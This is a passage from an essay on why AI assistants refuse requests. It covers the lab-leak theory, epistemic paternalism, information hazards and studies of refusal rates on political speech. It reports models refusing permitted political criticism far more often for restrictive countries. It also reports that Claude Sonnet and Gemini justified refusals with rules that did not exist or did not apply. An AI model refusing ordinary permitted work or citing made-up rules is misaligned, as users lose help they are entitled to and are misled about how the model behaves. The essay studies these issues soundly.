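Joshi's argument would have required Facebook to be able to rule out important new evidence in February. The reversal shows that it could not, even though it had consulted experts. It does not show that the claim was true, and Facebook did not say that it was. The rule as worded applied to claims that the virus was man-made, so it did not cover the version of the theory in which a naturally occurring virus escaped from a laboratory's collection. Users who read that the claim had been debunked may not have noticed the difference.

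The US government's position on the origin of COVID-19 also changed. *Facebook Won't Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* (WTTW News, 2021) reports that President Biden's administration treated a laboratory origin as a fringe theory for months before he ordered intelligence officials to "redouble" their efforts to find the origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) now presents a laboratory as the true origin. *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the former official Anthony Fauci of promoting a "preferred narrative" of natural origin. A developer that relied on the US government to decide which theory was false would have had to reverse its policy, even though scientists had not settled the question.

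The psychologist Lisa Fazio told reporters in 2021 that content moderation "shouldn't be static" and that the best answer to some questions is "we don't know yet". An assistant can give that answer, but a moderator can only leave a post up, label it or take it down.

### Refusals learned in training

Facebook could change its rule in a day because the rule was a line in a list. A developer that has trained a model to refuse must retrain it and then check that the refusal has gone. OpenAI concedes that its models' training can lag behind its written policy. Web search, which many assistants have, only partly solves the problem. A model might find a new report on the virus's origin, summarise it correctly and still refuse to argue for the theory it supports, because the model learned to refuse such requests before the report existed.

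Training can also make a model refuse more than anyone intended. A model that has learned to decline essays arguing that a virus was man-made may also decline essays arguing that a natural virus escaped from a lab, since the requests look alike. This mistake is hard to discover because the user has no essay to show anyone and may not know what it would have contained. People whose posts Facebook removed, by contrast, knew what they had written and could complain about it.

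If a developer wants its assistant to treat some disputed claims as false, it would do better to list those claims in written instructions that it can edit than to train the model to refuse. Mistakes would then be easier to correct, although someone would still have to notice them.

### How gullible people are

Joshi argues that a censor also has to show that many people would draw the wrong conclusion from what they heard, and he doubts that they generally would. He cites psychologists who think that people evolved to be wary of deception, that they check new claims against what they already believe, and that attempts at mass persuasion with false information often fail.

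Millar (2024), in *Epistemic obligations and free speech*, thinks people are much easier to mislead. In one experiment Millar describes, participants were warned that a statement's source was unreliable, read the statement three times over two weeks, and still judged it probably or certainly true almost 70% of the time. Even people who know that the Pacific is the largest ocean find the claim that the Atlantic is the largest a little less inaccurate each time they read it. Corrections help, but in a wide range of cases researchers could no longer detect any benefit after three days.

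Millar uses this evidence to argue for restrictions without appealing to any harm beyond the false beliefs themselves:

1. Everyone has an epistemic obligation to avoid unnecessary exposure to misinformation.
2. Search engines and social media regularly supply misinformation, and most people cannot reasonably be expected to give them up.
3. If people cannot reasonably be expected to meet an obligation alone but could easily meet it together, they ought to act together.
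4. So citizens ought to support laws that stop these services from regularly supplying misinformation.

The third step is Millar's Shared Obligation Principle. Suppose a child has lost a treasured object in an enormous field. No passer-by has to spend hours searching alone, but if dozens could find it quickly together, each ought to help. Millar does not insist on outright bans, and suggests that making misinformation less visible might work better.

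The principle is plausible. Millar's evidence makes it hard to share Joshi's optimism about the public, and so do the experiments in which language models promoted conspiracy theories. But the effects of conversations that argued against such theories lasted at least two months, far longer than those of the corrections Millar cites. Millar also mentions an exception, which is that people are largely not influenced by false statements if they rate the statements' accuracy as they read. An assistant could ask a user to do this with an essay it has written.

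Showing gullibility is therefore the easiest part of Joshi's burden for a developer to meet, and identifying the falsehoods is harder. Millar counts as misinformation only false claims that publicly available evidence can show to be false, and says professional fact-checkers widely agree on such claims. The claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory does not meet that definition today. But in February 2021 Facebook thought health experts had debunked the claim that the virus was man-made, and anyone who applies Millar's definition will sometimes make the same kind of mistake. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that using expert consensus to guide AI systems risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, but that relying on free speech alone also risks overconfidence in a fallible process.

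### Interfering for people's own good

A developer that refuses in order to protect its users' beliefs practises a form of epistemic paternalism. Joshi quotes a definition of it as interfering intentionally and significantly with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Alvin Goldman wrote the standard treatment of the subject in 1991, and Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the practice in a 2013 book.

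Judges who keep misleading evidence from a jury are paternalists in this sense, because they do not ask the jurors' permission and want them to reach a more accurate verdict. Telling the jurors to be careful would not be enough. Millar cites Ahlstrom-Vij to support the view that people who try to overcome their own biases will probably fail. In one study, repetition made claims seem truer to participants even after researchers had explained this effect, warned them that half the statements they were about to read were false, and told them not to let repetition sway them.

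This is a good reason not to leave everything to the individual, but a judge's ruling, unlike a developer's refusal policy, affects only one trial, and the lawyers on both sides know what the jury has not heard and can appeal. Joshi accepts that censorship is easier to justify when its effects are local, when one party knows far more than the other, or when the claim hardly matters. An arithmetic tutor for seven-year-olds could reasonably decline to argue that seven times eight is 54, but a general assistant has hundreds of millions of adult users, and some of them know more about viruses than the people who wrote its policy.

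In *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, Joshi (2025) adds that interference on one question can distort people's beliefs about others, because pieces of evidence interact. Suppose an assistant avoids mentioning past laboratory accidents so that users will not doubt the animal origin of Covid-19. Even if the virus did come from animals, those users will underestimate how often laboratories have accidents, and may oppose safety rules they would otherwise support.

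Jeremy Fantl worries instead about arguments that ordinary people cannot refute. On his account, an open-minded person is willing to be persuaded by an argument if she has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and cannot find a flaw. Zeno's argument that nothing moves has a flaw, but most people who heard it in ancient Greece could not have found it. If they had been open-minded in Fantl's sense, they would have lost their knowledge that things move.

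Joshi replies that common sense can outweigh such an argument, so people may go on believing in motion even if they can't say where Zeno went wrong. This reply works for motion, which everyone can see, but not for the genetics of coronaviruses, which most people have no common sense about. A language model can produce a technical argument on that subject that hardly any of its readers could fault, so Fantl's worry seems more serious for assistants than for Zeno's arguments.

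An assistant need not refuse to argue for a claim about a virus's origin just because the reader cannot assess the argument. The reader can withhold belief and ask what virologists think of it. Arguing for either side can also teach users some caution. Someone who asks for the best case that the virus came from a laboratory, and then for the best case that it came from an animal, may find both compelling, and should realise that finding such an essay compelling is not much reason to believe it.

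### Whether an assistant lends credibility

An essay's having come from a respected source may count in its favour even if a reader can answer every argument in it. Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, makes this point about universities that invite speakers. An invitation is higher-order evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere. If the speaker's view is false, this evidence misleads people, and a rebuttal from the next speaker does not fix that, because it answers the speaker's arguments without showing that the university was wrong to think the speaker worth hearing. Levy concludes that universities sometimes have an epistemic reason not to invite someone.

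As a reason for an assistant to refuse, Levy's argument applies better when the assistant chooses the position than when the user does. On Levy's account, speakers gain credibility when a prestigious host selects them, and people who select themselves, like a crank on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner, gain none. Many people regard assistants as knowledgeable, so if someone asks for the three most plausible explanations of the outbreak, the assistant may lend credibility to the ones it picks. But when a user asks for the strongest case for a laboratory origin, the user has chosen the position and the assistant has only carried out the request.

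Refusing to argue for claims thought false can make other false claims more credible. Levy contrasts YouTube, where anybody can post a video, with Netflix, which chooses its films and so lends them a little credibility. An assistant that argues for almost any position on request is like YouTube. If it starts to decline claims that its developer considers false, users can infer that the developer found nothing badly wrong with the claims it will still defend, including any false ones that the policy misses. A user may still pass on an essay the assistant wrote to people who don't know it was written on request, but a note at the top would reduce that risk.

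Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, point out that a university that excludes dissenters also gives the public a reason to doubt its other conclusions, because nobody seems free to challenge them. Levy accepts that excluded speakers can exploit this, and thinks that whether refusing a hearing is riskier than giving one is partly an empirical question. The answer may vary by issue. *Not Up for Debate* argues that there can be epistemic reasons to deny someone a platform on an unsettled question, and epistemic reasons to allow it on a settled one.

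Peters and Nottelmann also describe an experiment in which 47 people discussed compensation for an accident victim in groups that included a planted dissenter. The dissenter gave the same arguments every time, but some groups knew that the dissenter was playing devil's advocate. Members of those groups produced fewer thoughts on both sides of the question than people who believed the dissent was sincere. The study is small, but it supports Mill's preference for opponents who mean what they say. An assistant that argues whichever side it is asked to is always a devil's advocate, so its essays may do less than a sincere opponent's to make readers consider both sides.

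### Asserting a claim and reporting its evidence

Joshi's argument is about blocking evidence, and an assistant that will not assert that the virus came from a laboratory has not blocked any. It can still set out all the evidence for the theory and change its verdict when more arrives. A speaker is justified in not asserting a claim whenever they lack good enough grounds for it. Joshi's burden does not apply to this kind of refusal, and a developer that thinks a claim is false should not want its assistant to assert it.

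The burden applies in full when a user asks what evidence supporters of the theory rely on and the assistant refuses to say. The user then loses the material that could show the assistant's verdict is wrong. To justify this, the developer would need reason to think both that the theory is false and that users would learn nothing of value from the evidence for as long as the policy lasts.

A persuasive essay on request is an intermediate case. It usually contains no new evidence, but evidence is often hard to understand until somebody has assembled it into an argument. A developer whose model refuses to write one should therefore be able to show that readers would end up with worse beliefs after the essay than after a neutral summary. The persuasion experiments suggest that this is likely if the model may invent facts, and much less likely if it has to be accurate. A rule against invented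 evidence is also easier to defend on Joshi's terms, because he does not count it as censorship to stop a website from publishing stories its operators made up and do not believe.

Refusing to help with research could do the most damage. Joshi stresses that censorship discourages people from looking for evidence as well as from sharing it. If an assistant refuses to compare published genetic sequences for a virologist because her hypothesis is supposedly debunked, she may never get the result that would have settled the matter.

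### Warning people in advance

Joshi suggests a gentler alternative to censorship, which the philosopher Endre Begby calls evidential pre-emption. A speaker makes a claim and warns listeners that others will contradict it. Begby (2021), in *Evidential Preemption*, observes that if we are justified in believing a speaker, we are normally also justified in assuming that the speaker has considered a fair sample of the evidence. When we later meet the opposing view, we can suppose that the speaker had already considered it. An assistant could warn users that they will see the claim that the outbreak's location proves a laboratory origin, and tell them that this does not follow. Users could still read the argument and make up their own minds.

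Suppose a listener is 90% confident in a claim, and a stranger, Jones, then denies it. If Jones would be three times as likely to deny a false claim as a true one, the listener's confidence should fall to 75%. But if a trusted friend had warned the listener that Jones would deny the claim whether or not it was true, the denial would give no evidence either way, and the listener could remain 90% confident.

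Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, objects that a warning about disagreement doesn't by itself give the listener a reason to discount it. A listener who learns only that Jones will disagree, and not that Jones is unreliable, should lower her confidence to 75% on hearing the warning instead of waiting for Jones to speak. A warning can even make a speaker less believable. If a passer-by tells you that it is two o'clock but that other people may say it is four, you should trust her less than if she had just told you the time. If a law professor warns you what people in a bar will say about a Supreme Court decision, you can discount what they say because you already had reason to trust her over them, but her warning gives you no reason to discount other law professors. Begby had already argued, in reply to similar criticism from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, that warnings work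 best when the listener has good reason to trust the speaker and knows nothing about the person who will disagree. Butzer answers that the listener has still learned that somebody disagrees, and should take that into account immediately.

Butzer's objection seems right about warnings that give no reasons, but an assistant can also explain what is wrong with an argument, and users can then check the explanation. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people gain some protection against misleading techniques, such as citing fake experts, when someone explains in advance how those techniques work.

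Warnings can also do harm that refusals do not. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes a bubble, in which people do not hear certain voices, from an echo chamber, in which they have learned to distrust them. An assistant that refuses to present the laboratory theory may leave its users in a bubble, which they can escape by reading one good article. If it keeps telling them not to trust the theory's supporters, they may read the article and dismiss it. Begby himself recognises that pre-emption can be used to groom people so that they cannot benefit from contrary evidence.

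An assistant should therefore warn users about particular bad arguments and give its reasons. It has good grounds to warn them that the location of the outbreak does not settle the question of its origin, but not to warn them against every scientist who favours a laboratory origin. Experts disagree on that question, so the assistant is in the same position as the law professor whose colleagues disagree with her.

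## Refusing because true information is dangerous

A developer may also want its assistant to decline a request when the answer would be true. In a passage that Joshi quotes from the 1874 edition of *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, the English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen observed that a censor may suppress an opinion because it is true, or because its truth is doubtful, if he thinks people had better not discuss it. Mill's argument that censors assume their own infallibility does not cover this censor, because he has not called the opinion false.

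Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993) explains that Stephen valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and wanted to weigh its advantages and disadvantages in each case. A request for a procedure that makes a coronavirus spread more easily would be an easy case for him. A developer refuses such a request because the procedure might work, so it need not doubt the information to justify refusing.

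The epistemic justification of free speech cannot provide a reason to withhold true information that is dangerous. A user who receives a working procedure learns something true, so refusing leaves that user knowing less. The developer could claim to be protecting the user's beliefs if the answer were false, but not when it is true. It refuses because people might die, and someone who defends free speech for the sake of knowledge can accept that reason only if they also value things other than knowledge.

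According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill thought society should tolerate a good deal of harmful speech, but not where harm would follow before anyone could reply. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but a speaker who says so to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. This test suits claims that other people can answer, but not instructions, because discussion cannot refute a procedure that works.

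### Harm is also a matter of opinion

Mill had already answered part of Stephen's objection in 1859, when he wrote that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion". Joshi builds on this remark. A censor who does not claim an opinion is false still claims that spreading it would do more harm than good, and may be wrong about that.

Suppose a developer has its assistant decline to argue that Covid-19 came from a laboratory because readers might harass virologists. The developer may have no view on whether the theory is true, but it has to believe that such essays would lead to harassment, that refusing to write them would prevent much of it, and that preventing it matters more than any good the essays would do. Joshi points out that researchers can run experiments on whether a belief helps or harms individuals, but can hardly run them on entire societies. A belief's effects may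 also change over time. A theory that provokes harassment early in a pandemic might, five years later, mostly interest people who write laboratory safety rules.

The developer cannot really stay neutral about whether the theory is true, either. If a laboratory accident caused the pandemic, a public that does not know this may tolerate the conditions that led to it. The value of the essays therefore depends partly on whether the theory is true, which people can judge only by discussing the evidence. To test the developer's belief that the theory is dangerous without spreading it, people would have to debate that belief freely while saying very little in the theory's favour.

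Some inaccurate beliefs are useful. Joshi gives the example of a weak team that plays better because it overrates its chances. But such a belief stops being useful when it is too far from the truth, so a censor who protects it should at least let through evidence that it is badly wrong. This is difficult when the evidence is spread across many reports. Suppose officials suppress reports of minor lapses at virus laboratories to avoid alarming people, but would allow any report that revealed a serious danger. If fifty technicians each report one minor lapse, the officials will suppress all fifty reports, even though together they would have revealed a serious danger.

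Joshi also thinks censors share the blame for what other people do in ignorance. Someone who hides evidence that would have cleared a defendant is responsible for the wrongful conviction, even if the court acted reasonably on what it had. A developer whose refusals kept voters from learning about laboratory accidents would bear some responsibility for the next accident. The developer's share would usually be small, since voters have other sources.

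### A thesis and a set of instructions

A developer can justify withholding instructions more easily than withholding a disputed thesis. To withhold a procedure for altering a virus, it has to show that the procedure would help someone cause an outbreak. Experts can publish and dispute assessments of that risk without publishing the procedure. With a thesis, the evidence about harm overlaps with the evidence about truth, so suppressing either makes the other harder to assess.

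Instructions also do harm differently from arguments. An essay that leads a reader to harass a virologist does harm by changing the reader's mind, whereas instructions give new abilities to someone who may have decided long ago to do harm. Joshi quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that a state may not justify restricting speech by pointing to harmful acts that people committed merely because the speech convinced them that the acts were worth committing. Scanlon's reason was that a state should treat its citizens as able to make up their own minds. His principle limits only governments, but a company that respects its users' judgment has reason to make the same distinction between persuading people and giving them new abilities.

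Volokh's *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005) draws a similar line for American law. He would tentatively let the government ban publishing information on how to build nuclear or biological weapons, but not speech that urges people to build them. He argues that banning the information might keep it from terrorists, while banning the advocacy would do little to reduce their desire for weapons. Calls for violent revolution also usually contain criticism of the existing order that other people have reason to hear, whereas weapon designs do not.

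Joshi accepts that suppressing a truth is sometimes right. If a demon would destroy the world unless people concealed a trivial fact about yesterday's weather, they should conceal it, because the harm is certain and hardly anyone needs the fact. A procedure for making a virus more dangerous is fairly close to this case, although the harm is much less certain and a few scientists do need the details. The theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory is nothing like the demon case, because many people have reason to want to know if it is true.

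### Kinds of dangerous information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will spread and either cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a capable person to cause harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which ideas are especially potent, even if they are already public.

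Attention hazards weaken the common objection to refusals that the information is on the internet anyway. People who want to cause harm face what Bostrom calls a vast search task, because there are countless ways to do it and most would fail. An assistant that ranked the published methods by effectiveness would do that search for them, even if it told them nothing new about any one method.

Refusals can also draw attention to the information they withhold. Someone who notices that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

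Bostrom's classification also covers film spoilers and embarrassing facts about one's friends, so a developer cannot justify a refusal just by calling something an information hazard. He does not try to weigh the harms against the benefits, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. When the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, telling them the rest may be the remedy.

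### Uses for the same information

Volokh is more concerned with the benefits. He writes about speech that makes it easier to commit crimes or cause other harm, and shows how much ordinary writing this includes. Chemistry textbooks explain explosives, detective novels describe murders that are hard to solve, and a newspaper that reveals a secret wiretap may warn a criminal as well as expose an abuse of power. Most people who read these works use them lawfully.

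Volokh would therefore let the law restrict such speech in only a few situations. It could bar speakers from giving the information to particular people they know are likely to use it for a crime. It could bar anyone from publishing information with virtually no lawful use, such as other people's passwords. And it could restrict information that could cause extraordinary harm, by which he means something like tens of thousands of deaths in one incident. He would protect the rest even if it slightly raised the number of murders, a harm he thinks we have to accept to have free speech.

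These rules mostly concern publications. An author cannot know who will read a manual, but users sometimes tell an assistant why they want information. If a user has said that he wants to poison his neighbour, the assistant should decline questions about poisons that it would answer for a novelist. Users can lie about their purpose, so for the most dangerous requests a developer cannot rely on what they say about themselves. An assistant can also answer follow-up questions and correct a user's mistakes, so it may help someone do much more than they could with written material alone, even if that material is easy to find.

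### Knowledge for many, power for one

How much an answer adds to public inquiry depends on what many people learn from it. One person who draws a foolish conclusion hardly changes what a large group believes, and others can correct the mistake. But one person with dangerous instructions may be enough to cause harm.

Suppose ten million people ask how to make a virus more dangerous, and one of them wants to start an epidemic that would kill a million people. If a detailed answer raises that person's chance of success by one in ten thousand, it will cause 100 deaths on average. Now suppose ten million people ask how to open a bicycle lock, and the answer lets a thousand thieves among them steal one more bicycle each. Millions of other people learn whether they can trust their locks.

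Most people who ask about the virus would lose little if the assistant left out the exact steps. To form a view about virus research, they need to know that laboratories can alter viruses, what scientists have learned from doing so, and how often laboratories have accidents, all of which an assistant can explain.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Volokh thinks the probability of a catastrophe is so hard to estimate that courts should not try, so he relies on how bad the harm would be. Applied carelessly, that approach would justify far too many refusals, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any fact about viruses to a catastrophe.

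A developer should therefore also ask how much the particular answer would help. Volokh suggests that detailed information helps a criminal more than general information, that obvious facts help very little, and that information only one source has helps more than information available everywhere. He describes a lawsuit against the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that had sold about 13,000 copies. After the suit, volunteers posted the text online, which made it easier to get.

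### People who need the details

Some people, most clearly scientists who work on defences against disease, have good reasons to want the details that a developer withholds. Volokh discusses a 2001 paper about a modified mouse virus that resisted vaccination. The paper advanced science and alerted governments to a possible threat, but it also made the threat worse. He warns that secrecy in such fields could hinder people developing defences more than people planning attacks.

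A developer can reduce this drawback by giving fuller answers to researchers whose identity and work it has checked. But the company then decides who may use its best tools for this research, and a capable scientist without a well-known employer may be denied access. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as dangerous. Developers' safety staff and approved researchers could come to think the same way.

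Computer security experts also argue that publishing a weakness gets it fixed. Volokh gives the example of Kryptonite bicycle locks, which people found they could easily open with a ballpoint pen. The company first said the locks still deterred theft, but as the details spread, it offered free replacements and expected to send out more than 100,000. The company could have ignored a vague complaint that its locks were unsafe. In software, experts often tell the maker about a flaw first and publish the details if the maker does nothing.

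This argument is strong when somebody can fix the weakness quickly, so it is much weaker for viruses. A company can replace a lock within months, but a new vaccine may take years, and some diseases still have none. Developers therefore have more reason to let assistants explain security flaws than how to make a disease worse. The case is harder when hospitals or power stations cannot easily update their computers, because attackers may have a long time to exploit a flaw.

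Bystanders also have an interest in knowing what risks they face. Someone who lives near a virus laboratory may want to know whether its safety measures work. Volokh points out that experts' silence about weaknesses is reassuring only if the experts are free to describe them.

General statements may not satisfy a bystander who distrusts the people making them. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, because he saw no plausible reason the public needed the technical details. The article was meant to show that official secrecy had failed. Volokh replies that without the details, the public would have had only the author's word against the government's. The scholar James Ferguson had suggested that the energy secretary could have confirmed in a sworn statement that the design was accurate, but Volokh doubts that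 a government would often be willing to do this.

Independent experts could examine the dangerous details in confidence and publish a judgment of how serious the risk is, which an assistant could then pass on to anyone who asked. Bystanders would learn less than they would from an open debate, but they would have a more credible judgment than a laboratory or an AI company could give them.

### Keeping these refusals within limits

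The epistemic argument cannot justify refusing to provide dangerous information, but it gives reasons to limit such refusals. An assistant that will not explain how to alter a virus should still discuss the history of such research, the general science, the accidents and the debate over whether governments should fund it. Refusing these topics too would withhold knowledge that would help many people without helping anyone make a weapon.

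Exceptions also tend to grow. Bostrom thinks that perhaps the strongest reason to allow no exceptions is that each one weakens the general norm of seeking and reporting the truth. A developer that already filters information about weapons could easily extend the filter to a political claim that somebody calls dangerous. The distinction between a thesis and instructions is a reason not to, because the claim gives readers no new means of hurting anyone.

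The refusal itself should also stay open to debate. If a user asks, an assistant should provide the best case that its developer's rules on biology are too strict, including any evidence that the refusals do not work. Such discussion is how a developer could learn that it has misjudged the harm, and it rarely requires the dangerous details.

Assistants should be open about refusing here too. If an assistant quietly alters a procedure instead, a virologist may waste months on it. But an open refusal can create an attention hazard. If an assistant explained every step of a process except one, it would reveal which step mattered most. A developer can avoid this by announcing the general category that it withholds and declining everything in it at the same level of detail. A broader category makes each refusal less revealing but leaves more legitimate questions unanswered.

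Developers also need to revisit these decisions, because the effects of instructions can change over time, as Joshi argues the effects of beliefs do. A new vaccine could make a procedure much less dangerous, and free copies elsewhere could make refusing to provide it nearly pointless, as happened with *Hit Man*. A more capable model could have the opposite effect if it can guide an untrained user through steps that earlier models could only describe.

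## Whether assistants narrow the range of viewpoints

If one assistant leaves out an argument, a user can try another, but this helps only if the other assistant includes it. Assistants could narrow the range of viewpoints people encounter by all refusing to present the same ones. They could also narrow it without refusing anything, for example if they all gave the same few considerations to everyone who asked about the origin of Covid-19. Changing refusal policies could fix the shared refusals but might not make the answers more varied.

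### Criticism of restrictive governments

The most detailed evidence of shared refusals is in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 its researchers put seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for political criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether an authority had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. The last two were for an argument justifying violence against the authority and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence.

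The requests concerned ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them. For each jurisdiction the researchers chose four targets, such as the King of Thailand or the Turkish government, and made every request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. Automatic classifiers labelled each response as refusal or compliance, and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. A flyer that praised its target, or was neutral about it, counted as a refusal, so the refusal figures include evasive replies.

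Models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. In the Board's statistical model, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive jurisdiction as for a permissive one. That estimate is imprecise because there were only ten jurisdictions, and its confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27.

The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined 41% of the opinion questions for both groups of jurisdictions, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence, so they were not simply avoiding restrictive countries as a subject.

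The average also hides large differences between models. The Board reports these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
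| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Users could get a flyer against the Saudi government from Grok 4 Fast or Gemini 3 Flash, so the ten models together did not shut out the criticism, at least for users who can choose their model. Google's two models behaved quite differently from each other, which suggests that a single company policy did not cause the gap.

### The reasons models gave

Some models cited rules in their refusals that they did not follow. Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's name for version 4.5) refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince and the King of Thailand. Some of its refusals stated that it does not produce such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. As far as the Board could tell, no such rule existed. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting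 the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia.

The Oversight Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable. A false explanation is probably worse for the user than none. A user who is told that an assistant never criticises political leaders will assume that it treats them all alike, and will have no reason to check.

Concern for the user's safety may explain some of the gap. In the flyer request, the user said a protest was taking place in the country, and someone who hands out flyers in Riyadh against the crown prince could go to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation.

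It does not explain the result for Taiwan, which protects political speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions, largely because of the two Claude models. Obedience to Chinese censorship would not explain that rate either, because Beijing is unlikely to object to a flyer attacking Taiwan's president. A general wariness of disputes that involve China seems a more likely cause.

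When models did give opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments than restrictive ones, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 for permissive ones. Danger is a reason not to attend a protest, but it has no bearing on whether the protesters are right. A user who asked about the merits of the protest could easily mistake a warning about risk for a judgment that the protesters are wrong. These results come mostly from a few models that rarely declined to give an opinion, such as Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models.

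The study used only seven prompts, all in English. The researchers reached the models through developers' interfaces rather than the apps most people use, turned off the optional safety filters, and instructed the models to follow the user's request exactly, so ordinary products may refuse more often. Developers have also updated their models since March. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and made one of the ten models, but the Board says the company had no part in the research.

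Nobody knows what caused the gap. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Nicolas Suzor thinks inadequate checks by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. The cause makes little difference to a user in Brisbane who wants to protest about events in China, but it matters to developers because a deliberate rule is much easier to remove than a tendency the model learned from its training data.

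### How refusals have changed since 2024

Assistants used to refuse much more often. In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) gave five chatbots 28 prompts on controversial but lawful topics. Ten prompts had the form "Some people argue X. What are their arguments?", and 18 asked for a Facebook post taking one side. The chatbots supplied the arguments 94% of the time on average but wrote only 39% of the posts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote none of them.

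Many of the refusals were one-sided. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Inflection's Pi each wrote a post saying that Covid-19 did not leak from a Chinese laboratory but refused to write one saying that it did. Claude refused both, and a chatbot from AI21 Labs wrote both. Four of the five would argue for transgender women's participation in women's tournaments but not against it, and the same four would oppose a ban on abortion but not support one. A user who tried another chatbot after a refusal would therefore often have met the same refusal, though both chatbots would have readily written the opposite argument.

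Even the 94% figure reflects lenient scoring. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama asked Pi why some people oppose transgender women's participation, and they counted its answer as acceptable although it used 55 words to give the reasons and 92 to argue against them.

By the following year refusals had fallen sharply. In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 64 prompts each, again including some on the laboratory theory. All six models from American and French companies answered every request for arguments for a position. The share of requested posts that the models wrote rose from 0% to 58% for Anthropic, from 33% to 85% for Google and from 56% to 68% for OpenAI, while xAI's Grok 4 wrote every post. The comparison is rough, because the researchers changed the set of prompts and submitted each one only once.

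The refusals that remain mostly concern text that a user might publish. This makes some sense because a post can reach people who did not ask for it and do not know that a model wrote it. But readers lose little if a model refuses to write a post but gives the same arguments in another form. A user can turn an assistant's list of reasons for suspecting a laboratory leak into a post in a few minutes, although the refusal matters more to someone who struggles to write.

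The Future of Free Speech, the group behind both tests, also found modest evidence of what it calls soft moderation, in which a model argues against the position the user asked for. If developers replace refusals with such answers, refusal rates will fall, but users won't get much more of the argument they wanted.

### Language and country

The same model can refuse more in one language than in another. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models, mostly released in 2024, for information about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies were refusals, but two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, and France's Mistral refused most in Arabic. Some of these refusals may be harmless, because a reply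 that claims no knowledge of a person may be accurate.

Noels and colleagues also counted omissions, cases where a model's description of a person left out an accusation or a piece of praise that at least 80% of the models' descriptions of that person included. GPT-4o, for example, did not mention a widely reported crime for 9% of the relevant figures from one group of developed countries. This method can show that one model differs from the rest, but it cannot detect anything that most models leave out, which is the kind of narrowing that would matter most.

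A developer's home country seems to affect refusals more than the language of the question does. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others at most 2.8%. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. The two groups differed much less on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain most of the difference between them.

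China's August 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before release. The Chinese model that refused least was based on a version released before those rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove regulation caused the refusals, but regulation is the most plausible explanation.

An answer could be worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Someone who had never heard of Liu would have been better off with a refusal.

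### State media in the training data

A government can also affect models it does not regulate, by filling the internet with its own account of events. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, examines this possibility. Osmonbekov (2026) reported on the research for Fortune in August, in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*.

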